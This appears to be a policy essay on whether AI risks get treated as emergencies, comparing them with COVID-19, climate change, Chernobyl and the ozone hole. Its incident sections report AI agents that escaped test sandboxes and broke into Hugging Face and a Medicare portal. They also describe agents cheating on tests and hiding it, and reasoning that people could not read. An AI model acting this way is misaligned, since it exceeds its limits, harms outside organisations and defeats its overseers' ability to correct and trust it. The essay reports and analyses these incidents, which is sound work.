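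The harm did not have to be local, either. New Zealand went into lockdown on 25 March, four days before it recorded its first COVID-19 death. Its people had seen the pictures from Italy, but its government also had epidemic models and advice from its own scientists, so we can't tell from this case how much the pictures mattered.

### What people can see of AI

Lay people can see a virus or a greenhouse gas only through the harm it does, but they can watch AI work. YouGov (2026) found that by February 2026, 63% of Americans had used AI and 23% used it regularly. Someone who watches a program finish a day's work in a few minutes has seen what AI can do, but hasn't yet seen it cause harm. That experience could make warnings about AI more believable, or it could equally persuade the user that such a helpful tool can't be very dangerous. Most people have only heard through the news about incidents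 in which AI agents broke into outside systems.

The best candidate for a widely felt harm is in the job market. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, roughly 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. The researchers say employers never hired these workers, rather than laying them off.

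Like the toll of a heatwave, this number is the difference between what happened and what a trend predicted. A graduate who gets no reply to an application cannot tell whether the firm is using AI instead, has lost a client or preferred somebody else. AI is also only one possible cause, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as others. RAISE US has its own interests here, since it has more than $500 million to spend on helping workers adapt, and its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

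Other data make it more plausible that AI explains part of the gap. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the largest American payroll company. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers, even after allowing for firm-wide shocks. Experienced workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. An update in August 2026, *No Widespread Displacement*, put the gap for young workers at 19%. The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) reports that among new graduates in the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. None of these figures measures how much of the missing 1.5 million is due to AI, and researchers needed payroll records or government data to find them.

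Workers have noticed much less. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned that summer. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. The question was about jobs people had lost, so it missed any that employers never offered. Workers can't report losing those jobs, which makes the shortfall hard to see.

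Everyone could see the technology outages of November 2026, but their cause was unclear. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the main ones. Microsoft's email and office software failed on 11 November. On 13 November, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase customers had payments delayed on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had outages on 17 November.

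The government said there was no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix and said AI was not involved. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, did describe an indirect link to AI at the NSA, where systems had failed to restart after staff patched security holes that AI had helped find. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, relays a broader claim by experts that most of the failures came from such repairs. That goes beyond what the companies have said. Apple, for instance, mentioned only an internal update.

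Many people suspected an attack instead. In *Tech Troubles*, a Rasmussen Reports survey of 1,050 likely voters, 46% thought the outages were part of a coordinated cyberattack on American infrastructure, 28% thought they were a coincidence and 26% were unsure. A breach of an unclassified CIA system became public two days after the survey ended, so it can't explain the answers. The published options did not include AI, so the results don't show how many voters blamed it. They do suggest that many people will suspect an enemy when they can see a harm but not its cause. If the US government had wanted to declare an emergency that week, the public would probably have accepted a foreign attacker as the reason more readily than any other threat.

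One danger has caused no visible harm. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithm, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and are absent from the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

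The public had to take all this on trust, and the official warnings were inconsistent. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal agencies said on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day the NSA, one of the three, issued a separate notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both statements could be true if the danger is serious but not immediate. Bitcoin owners could not learn from the companies' statement whether the mathematics that secures bitcoin was affected.

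Evidence of some of the most serious dangers from AI is kept secret for good reason, because a convincing public demonstration would cause much of the harm. Publishing a method for breaking encryption, for example, would help people break it, whereas COVID-19 case counts could be published without infecting anyone.

The warning nevertheless changed behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI brought the replacement of their own encryption forward by years, to the first half of 2027, and the government urged others to hurry. This is evidence against the visibility hypothesis, though weaker than it looks. The people who had to act first were officials and security engineers, who are used to working on flaws that have not yet hurt anybody, and the change requires very little of the public. In Salter's terms, a technocratic audience accepted the claim, but a popular audience facing lost income or confinement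 at home might want to see more first.

### Worry and acceptance

Americans are already worried about AI. In an October poll, eight in ten thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In the same poll, 64% called the pace of AI development too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026).

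Concern has also risen quickly. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in an earlier Quinnipiac poll, from March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Only about 3% of workers say they have lost a job to AI, so most of this worry must have another source. People may be reacting to what they have seen AI do, to warnings from the companies that build it, or to films.

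So people can worry a great deal about a harm they haven't felt. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because worrying about a harm isn't the same as accepting emergency measures against it, and none of these questions mentioned such a measure or its drawbacks. Respondents could call nearly everything important, and many did. Most also wanted the government to limit environmental harm and grow the economy, and about half wanted it to promote innovation.

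Dahlgren argues in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* that most people now agree that AI should be safe and that global warming needs solving, but that both fields lack political will. The comparison is persuasive on public opinion. But the studies of wildfires and shop visits are better guides to acceptance than any of these polls, because they measured what people gave up. Nobody has yet given the American public a comparable choice about AI, such as a vote on a measure that would slow it down and raise prices.

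The polls still matter because a public that thinks AI is moving too fast would probably put up less resistance to a law that slowed it. But the public does not itself have the power to act. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of Americans disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI, and that he nonetheless opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage.

Visibility seems to matter where AI has entered election campaigns. Data centres became a prominent issue in major races before the November midterms, and in October a majority of Americans opposed building more of them, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Data centres are large buildings that voters can see, and voters know who owns them. Opposition to them may slow AI a little by making computing power scarcer, but it would not make the models they run any safer.

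## Whether triggering events occur, and what they change

A single event can expose a harm that has gone unnoticed for years and suddenly make it urgent. Writers on AI call such an event a warning shot, and many people who worry about AI expect one to make governments act where argument has failed. They may be right, but only if a suitable event happens in time and leads to useful measures.

### How an event opens a chance for policy

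The American political scientist Thomas Birkland gave the standard account of such events, which he calls focusing events, in *After Disaster* (1997). A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, and the harm falls mainly on one place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time, so officials have little chance to prepare a reassuring version of what happened.

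Birkland compared how Congress reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After earthquakes, organised groups of seismologists and engineers pressed for measures to reduce future damage. No comparable group did so after hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain why even a shocking event may change nothing. Kingdon described three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem for government. In the solution stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and lobbying. Policy changes when the three meet, usually because someone with a proposal has been waiting for the moment, and the chance passes when people turn to other issues.

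The second break in the island republic's cable makes the problem obvious to everyone and creates demand for a response, but the response depends on what people had already prepared. If engineers have a costed plan for a second cable and the new government likes it, parliament may well pay for one. If the only plan available is the navy's, parliament will probably vote for the power to board trawlers.

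AI governance researchers have turned ideas like these into two checklists. One, based on a comparison of past disasters, lists five conditions that make an international agreement more likely: an established institution that governments trust, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, major powers with aligned incentives, and a solution that is ready to use.

In August 2026, advocates of a halt to the most advanced AI development published the other checklist, which has eight criteria for AI events. The event must be likely, and it must come early enough that people can still prevent something worse. It must be visceral, sudden enough to feel like a single moment, and unexpected enough to make people revise their beliefs. People must attribute it to AI, whether or not they are right. It must cause a backlash against AI development instead of enthusiasm for more of it. A response must be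 available, with well-placed people to promote it.

The backlash criterion reflects what its designers want. Someone who wanted better monitoring of AI companies rather than a halt could consider an event useful even if it caused no backlash.

### Chernobyl, ozone, COVID-19 and the weather

The five conditions fit four well-known precedents reasonably well.

| | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | COVID-19 | Weather disasters |
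|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted institution | International Atomic Energy Agency | UN Environment Programme | World Health Organization, with weak powers | UN climate talks, which need consensus |
| Clear cause | Yes | Mostly | Disputed origin | A change in the odds |
| Harm across borders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Aligned incentives | Yes, for a time | Yes | No | No |
| Ready solution | Draft guidelines | Substitutes and a framework treaty | Partly | For relief, but less so for emissions |
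| Agreement | Two conventions in five months | Montreal Protocol in two years | Pandemic Agreement in 2025 | None that one disaster brought about |

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. By the end of September, governments had adopted two binding conventions, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping each other after one. Negotiators could build on the International Atomic Energy Agency's existing voluntary guidelines on both subjects. The Soviet Union was also a member, which made the agency acceptable to both sides in the Cold War.

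Neither convention required safer reactors. Governments adopted a binding convention on nuclear safety only in 1994, and the last reactor at Chernobyl ran until 2000. Crises may produce quick agreement mainly on the parts of a problem that require the least from governments.

Two other nuclear accidents support the checklist. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released very little radiation and led to no treaty, although the United States tightened its own rules. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding international action plan, so severity alone doesn't explain why Chernobyl produced treaties.

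The ozone case is harder to fit into the eight criteria. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Industry resisted regulation for a decade. Then in 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Nobody could see or feel the loss, and researchers had not yet settled what caused it when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Countries nevertheless phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances under the treaty.

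Governments had agreed on a framework treaty before the ozone hole became public. Manufacturers, led by DuPont, expected to sell substitutes, and only a few firms had to change what they made. This suggests that how visceral a threat feels matters less when the solution is ready and cheap. For AI, the comparison is encouraging only if someone can offer companies a substitute for dangerous systems that earns them just as much, and nobody has found one yet.

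COVID-19 was a strong shock because it was visceral, sudden and, to most people, unexpected. Governments imposed sweeping national measures within weeks. Negotiating an international treaty took more than three years, and the treaty has no direct enforcement power and does not include the United States. A shock can therefore lead governments to confine their own citizens without making them willing to accept obligations to one another.

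Weather disasters recur, and each one looks much like disasters that happened before anyone worried about the climate. Scientists can often estimate how much warming raised the odds of a flood, but officials still have urgent and familiar work to do afterwards, such as rebuilding homes and strengthening river defences. After the 2003 heatwave, France introduced a national plan for warning and looking after vulnerable people, which was sensible but did nothing to reduce emissions. Because another disaster is always likely, no single one forces governments to deal with the cause.

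### What banks, ransomware and a pandemic have in common

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London research institute Chatham House, that a crisis may be the only way to get rapid, binding international rules on AI. The United States and China put national advantage first, and middle powers fear losing access to the technology. They think better summits won't change this, but a sufficiently damaging failure might. They studied three earlier crises to find out what helps governments make good use of such a crisis.

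The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once. Banks failed, credit froze, and more than $2 trillion in assets was lost. Central banks and finance ministries already had the powers and staff to intervene. Governments then turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system, and new international standards required banks to hold more capital. Poorer countries had little influence over these rules, although the crisis had hurt them too. Wilkinson and colleagues expect something similar with AI, in which unprepared countries may have to follow rules that others write.

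WannaCry was malicious software that locked people's files and demanded payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and forced hospitals to cancel appointments. A researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain centralised its response to cyber crises afterwards. Very little changed internationally, because no international body had the authority to respond or a plan ready.

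The study cites COVID-19 as a warning that even a large, urgent crisis may not make countries cooperate. Governments disputed the virus's origin, many citizens distrusted the experts, and rich countries secured vaccines for themselves first. The World Health Organization was too weak to coordinate the response.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that in a productive crisis, the problem is undeniable, the harm falls equally on all major powers, people trust the field's experts, and institutions are ready to respond. They recommend drafting treaties in advance, in parts that negotiators can combine to suit the crisis, and giving AI safety institutes formal emergency duties. They cite the 2016 agreement to cut hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. The agreement moved quickly partly because an American-led draft had been ready for years.

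Because the three crises were chosen for their variety, comparing them can't show which of these features mattered most. The study also treats blame as an obstacle, because governments can point to a culprit instead of admitting that they share the danger. But nearly everyone blamed the Soviet Union for Chernobyl, and governments still reached agreement within months. After COVID-19, the lack of an agreed cause seems to have hindered agreement more than the search for a culprit did.

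Equal harm may be the hardest condition for an AI incident to meet. If an incident damages American companies but not Chinese ones, the American government could easily conclude that it must catch up, or that China was responsible. AI also has no institution comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, although the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2026.

### The AI record so far

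The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 created an opportunity for AI policy without a disaster. ChatGPT reached about 100 million users in two months and drew the attention of many politicians who had ignored AI. European legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act, which they were already negotiating. Several countries set up AI safety institutes to test models. Governments also met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and signed a non-binding declaration.

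ChatGPT showed what AI could do. In 2026 the public learned that some AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had done things nobody had asked them to do.

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack computer systems, and had reduced some of their safeguards and given them no direct internet access. The models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to copy them.

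Later evidence was more worrying than OpenAI's first account, which described models "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. About 1,200 joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports Painter's testimony that the agents had also developed ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it.

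Members of Congress responded almost immediately. On 23 July the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident and could pay up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In September another bipartisan pair proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin (2026), *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators liable when agents hack others (Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

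Passing a law proved much harder than proposing one. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" controlled by the companies themselves, but the bill failed under a fast-track procedure that a single objection can stop (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). He had told Everett and Gold (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that passing an AI bill before the November elections would be impossible. Lieu still hoped to pass his own bill before the end of the year, but it remained in committee in late November.

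Lieu's bill might not cover the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began during a test, and one of the models involved was an unreleased prototype. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, it could protect people against some future incidents but miss another breach like this one.

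Australia's incident happened first but became public later. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but did not tell Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

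The Australian government made the breach public in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The incident also strengthened the case for an AI safety law that the government plans to introduce in 2027. If that law passes, a fairly harmless breach will have led to protective measures in a country that builds few of the most advanced systems.

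Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company judged that the models had acted recklessly and had discounted signs that the systems were real. Meta confirmed a similar case in August, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. These disclosures added to the debate in Congress, but no law seems to have resulted from them alone.

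### How the Hugging Face breach scores

The Hugging Face breach is the best test so far of the eight criteria, because people know a good deal about it and it drew a strong political reaction. Some of the grades below are debatable.

| Criterion | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event occurred | Pass |
| Timely | It came before any catastrophe, but forecasts for 2027 leave little time to legislate | Uncertain |
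| Visceral | It hurt nobody and barely disrupted daily life | Fail |
| Sudden | The main news broke within a week, but important details took over two months | Uncertain |
| Unexpected | It surprised many politicians, but specialists had warned of such behaviour | Uncertain |
| Attribution | OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible | Pass |
| Backlash | It prompted kill-switch bills and a lawsuit, but also calls for more AI in defence | Uncertain |
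| Response available | Members of Congress had proposals, but no agreement on which to pass | Uncertain |

Successful attribution depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Hugging Face had caught and contained the intruding agent without identifying it. If the agent had been a freely downloadable model run by someone who stayed silent, investigators might never have learned who was behind it.

Some proposals predated the breach. On 25 June, almost a month before OpenAI's disclosure, a House member introduced a bill requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities in their models, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bipartisan FRONTIER Act also grew out of a June draft. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has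 since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better. The Act is a good example of Kingdon's point that the solutions offered after an event often come from older arguments, in this case over whether Washington or the states should regulate AI.

More harmful events might be more visceral but meet the other criteria less well, and the most frightening may be the hardest to blame on AI. If somebody used AI to design a virus, the pandemic would frighten everyone, but scientists might be unable to tell that AI had been involved. Governments would also want to use AI to develop vaccines.

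An attack on critical infrastructure would probably be easier to trace to AI, but its political effect would depend largely on whether it disrupted ordinary life. In 2021 a ransomware attack on billing systems led the American company Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline. Drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. A more sophisticated attack on Ukraine's electricity grid in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours and drew little attention abroad.

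AI-assisted attacks can also fail for simple reasons. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security company Dragos, told the September hearing about an attacker who used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The system quickly tried thousands of passwords. Liu reports that none worked because the utility had changed its default passwords. If the attack had cut off a city's water, it might have alarmed politicians far more than the Hugging Face breach did, without requiring more technical skill.

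### Will incidents lead to action?

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." The case for expecting action is that the incidents have already turned a hypothetical danger into one that politicians of both parties discuss in detail. Lieu and Moran produced a bill in two days, Australia is preparing a law, and Hawley has called for regulation despite opposition from much of his party and the White House. Proposals that fail now can also be revived after a larger event. Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but it led the American nuclear industry to set up a body for mutual inspections, which became the model for an international one after Chernobyl.

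Sceptics expect people to misread the incidents, get used to them or respond with more AI. The voters who suspected that a cyberattack caused the November outages show how readily people may blame a human enemy. At the September hearing, Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that slowing development would help China, but Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate uncontrolled. If fear of a rival prevails, politicians could respond to an AI accident by pushing to build AI faster.

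Getting used to incidents is partly reasonable. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that companies cannot control their agents, and that a break-in is four times as likely if they can't. One break-in raises that probability to about 31%, because the odds go from 1:9 to 4:9. If the official then learns that break-ins are common in badly configured tests, whoever runs them, another such case gives little reason to change the estimate. The official may stop worrying even though the first incident already justified a response. Companies can make it easier to stop worrying by presenting incidents as normal. OpenAI wrote that it expected attacks by AI agents to become more common.

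OpenAI tightened its test environments, accepting slower research, and gave Hugging Face access to its AI models to help the company strengthen its defences. This had a practical basis as well as a commercial one, since AI tools had already helped Hugging Face detect the break-in and analyse more than 17,000 recorded events afterwards (Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026)). But better defences at Hugging Face do not resolve whether OpenAI should have been running such a test, or who should have checked its safeguards first.

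The most serious objection is that society may not be able to recover from the decisive event. Chernobyl contaminated a large region, but governments survived it and could write conventions afterwards. If people permanently lost control of a far more capable AI system, nobody would be able to learn from the experience. On this view, society has to act on small incidents because they may be the only ones it can learn from.

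Critics of this scenario expect smaller failures to come first, and the Hugging Face case partly supports both sides. The company stopped the agents, and people learned a great deal from the episode. But the agents also tried to conceal what they had done, so more capable ones might leave no warning that anyone notices. When a senator asked Hobbhahn how far away AI systems were from communicating in ways humans could no longer clearly interpret, he answered, "Minus 12 months". Researchers had already seen reasoning in one OpenAI model that they could not fully understand.

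Waiting for a better warning shot therefore looks like a poor plan. The incidents so far have been useful evidence, but few people felt any harm from them, and the next larger event may be hard to attribute or come too late. Chatham House advises preparing measures now. This makes sense even if no crisis comes, because some of the measures, such as incident reporting, would still be useful.

On its own, the Hugging Face breach looks most like the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a frightening failure that did little direct harm and exposed weaknesses in one country's industry. The nuclear industry had set up an inspection body by the end of that year. By early December 2026, AI companies had started outside reviews and disclosed more incidents, but they had no comparable body, and Congress had passed no law in response to the breach.

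The incidents of 2026 look more like weather disasters. By mid-October, OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Each case had its own cause, such as a configuration error or an unpatched flaw, and its own fix. None forced governments to decide how much autonomy companies may give their systems. The comparison is imperfect because the Hugging Face breach was traced to a single company within five days, which nobody can do for a flood.

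## Who is held responsible for the threat

People use "attribution" for three separate questions: what *caused* a harm, who is *answerable* for it (who owes others an explanation, a remedy or compensation), and whether anyone *intended* it. Tracing the Hugging Face breach to OpenAI showed whose models had broken in, but not whether OpenAI should answer for the damage or whether anyone had intended it.

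The cause of damage can be known while intent and legal responsibility remain unsettled. On Christmas Day 2024, the oil tanker *Eagle S* dragged its anchor across the Gulf of Finland and broke a power cable and four data cables. Finnish prosecutors charged the captain and two officers. In October 2025, a Helsinki court dismissed the case, finding that prosecutors had not proved intent and that any negligence claim fell under the jurisdiction of the country where the ship was registered or the officers' home countries. NATO had responded long before the ruling. Within three weeks of the damage, it announced naval patrols to protect cables in the Baltic, where many of its members suspected Russia of sabotage.

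### Why an enemy helps

Suspicion of an enemy was enough for governments to send the warships. One reason is that states already have navies, police forces and intelligence services for catching or deterring hostile people. An enemy also watches what a government does, so a minister can plausibly argue that open debate would help the enemy and that delay would let it strike first. And much of the burden of fighting an enemy falls on the enemy, whereas cutting emissions or closing restaurants burdens the people who have to accept these measures.

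*Threats Without Enemies*, a 1993 book edited by Gwyn Prins, covers dangers including drought, ageing Soviet reactors and the thinning ozone layer. Its title is a useful name for such threats, which nobody creates on purpose and for which armies are usually the wrong response. People can still be responsible for them, as the designers and operators of the Chernobyl reactor were for an explosion they did not intend.

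Deudney, an American political scientist writing in 1991, thought that environmentalists should not try to blame an outside enemy. Environmental damage is a side effect of nearly everything people do, so the enemy is "we" rather than "they". He warned that if Americans came to see pollution as a threat to national security, they might resent deforestation in Brazil more than their own. Something similar has since happened with climate change. *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!* recounts that Boris Johnson told the UN Security Council in 2021 that climate change would bring "huddled masses" to "our borders". He was treating people displaced by climate change as part of the threat.

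### Which threats people react to

In *It's The End Of The World As We Know It*, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert (2006) argues that people evolved to react more strongly to threats from enemies. He thinks the human brain responds to threats that are intentional, offend people's morals, endanger them now and arrive suddenly. In his view, terrorism has all four features and global warming has none. He points out that Americans worried more about anthrax, which killed almost nobody, than about influenza, which killed hundreds of thousands of people a year.

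Experiments support him on intent. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and laypeople rated how harmful various acts were. The accidental and intentional acts did equal harm, but all three groups rated the intentional ones as more harmful. Judges and attorneys were more lenient than laypeople about accidents and just as severe about intentional harm.

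A larger survey supports part of Gilbert's account and undermines the rest. Friedman, in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, asked 3,000 Americans to compare 100 life-threatening risks, two at a time. They ranked terrorism third in priority for government action but 51st in deadliness, about level with bicycle accidents. Their ranking of the risks by deadliness was close to the true one (a correlation of 0.82). But their priorities followed deadliness much less closely than they followed value judgments about how unfair a risk is to its victims and how far the government has a duty to protect people from it. Terrorism ranked second on both.

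Respondents know that terrorists kill few people but think those deaths are especially wrong. That, rather than a failure of the brain to register unintentional harm, is apparently why people give intentional harm priority. Friedman allows that respondents may have used these judgments to justify preferences they held for other reasons. Still, anyone hoping to raise the alarm about a threat without an enemy may not move people much by telling them how many it kills.

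Gilbert's essay also compares terrorism with global warming, but they differ on all four of his features, so the comparison cannot show which feature causes the alarm. COVID-19 is a better test because it was immediate and sudden but had no intent and broke no moral rule. The lockdowns show that a securitizing move can succeed without an enemy, at least when the danger is fast. *Climate Change Is Morally Repugnant*, a blogger's reply to Gilbert, adds that many people are alarmed about the climate, and that a theory about everyone's brain cannot explain why some people are alarmed and others are not.

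### From a billion exhaust pipes to 180 producers

Billions of people burn fossil fuels, and no single car journey noticeably changes the weather, so for a long time it was hard to hold anybody responsible for a particular disaster. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) made this much easier. It covers 180 "carbon majors", the largest producers of fossil fuels and cement, some owned by investors and some by states.

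The researchers started with 226 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 from an international disaster database and kept the 213 that suited their method. For each heatwave, they took the average temperature over the affected region and dates, and worked out how the odds of such heat change as the planet warms, so that they could compare the odds at the time with those in the climate of 1850–1900. They then ran a climate model with and without each producer's emissions to find that producer's share of the warming, and calculated how that share had affected each heatwave.

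Climate change had made all 213 heatwaves in the study hotter and more likely. The typical heatwave of 2000–2009 was about 20 times more likely than it would have been in 1850–1900, and that of 2010–2019 about 200 times. The 180 producers accounted for about half of the added heat. The study attributed 0.33°C of the 1.30°C of global warming by 2023 to fourteen of them. Depending on the producer, one company's emissions were enough to make possible between 16 and 53 heatwaves that would otherwise have been virtually impossible, defined in the study as at least 10,000 times less likely.

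According to Carbon Brief's *Study links world's top oil and gas firms*, Saudi Aramco's emissions raised the odds of 51 heatwaves at least 10,000-fold but made the average heatwave only 0.04°C hotter. Both figures can be right because even a tiny increase is a large multiple when the starting odds are close to zero. An event that goes from one chance in a billion to one in 100,000 is 10,000 times more likely but still very unlikely. Many producers also meet the 10,000-fold threshold for the same heatwave, so the heatwave counts do not show each producer's share of the blame.

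Deciding who is responsible for a heatwave takes a judgment that physics can't supply. Quilcaille and colleagues assign all the emissions from a barrel of oil to the company that produced it, and none to the driver who burned it. This follows normal corporate accounting and is defensible, but someone else could reasonably divide the responsibility differently. The top producer on their list, with 53 heatwaves, is the former Soviet Union, which no longer exists and so can't be sued.

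On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion that Vanuatu had campaigned for. It held unanimously that countries have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. A country may break international law by failing to protect the climate, for example by licensing or subsidising fossil fuel production. An injured country can pursue any one of the countries responsible, even if many contributed to the harm. But to win compensation it must show, case by case, a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the breach and its loss. The opinion isn't binding and concerns states rather than companies, although a state can be responsible for failing to regulate its companies.

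Two months earlier, a German court had rejected a Peruvian farmer's claim against the energy company RWE because the flood risk to his house was too small. But the court accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for damage on another continent.

Climate change still has no enemy who intends the harm. Exxon's scientists forecast the warming fairly accurately from the late 1970s onwards, so the company could foresee the harm, but it was trying to sell oil, and the warming was a side effect. Better tracing of responsibility has produced defendants, and the usual remedy against a defendant is a lawsuit or a regulation. Better tracing may therefore do more to keep climate change in ordinary politics than to get it treated as an emergency.

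### Blaming a state for a virus

A virus, like carbon dioxide, has no intent, but governments blamed each other for COVID-19 almost at once. In March 2020 Donald Trump called it the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army had brought it to Wuhan. When Australia called for an independent inquiry that April, China responded with trade restrictions on barley, wine and other Australian goods.

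There are two main explanations of where the COVID-19 virus came from. One is that it passed from animals to people at the Huanan market in Wuhan. Many of the earliest known cases clustered around the market, and swabs from its stalls contained both the virus and DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. However, nobody has found an infected animal from the market. The other explanation is that the virus escaped from a laboratory, most likely the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied related bat coronaviruses. In 2018 the institute was a partner in a proposal to give such viruses a feature that the COVID-19 virus has and its closest known relatives lack. An American defence agency rejected the proposal, and there is no public evidence that the institute had the virus, or a close enough ancestor of it, before the outbreak.

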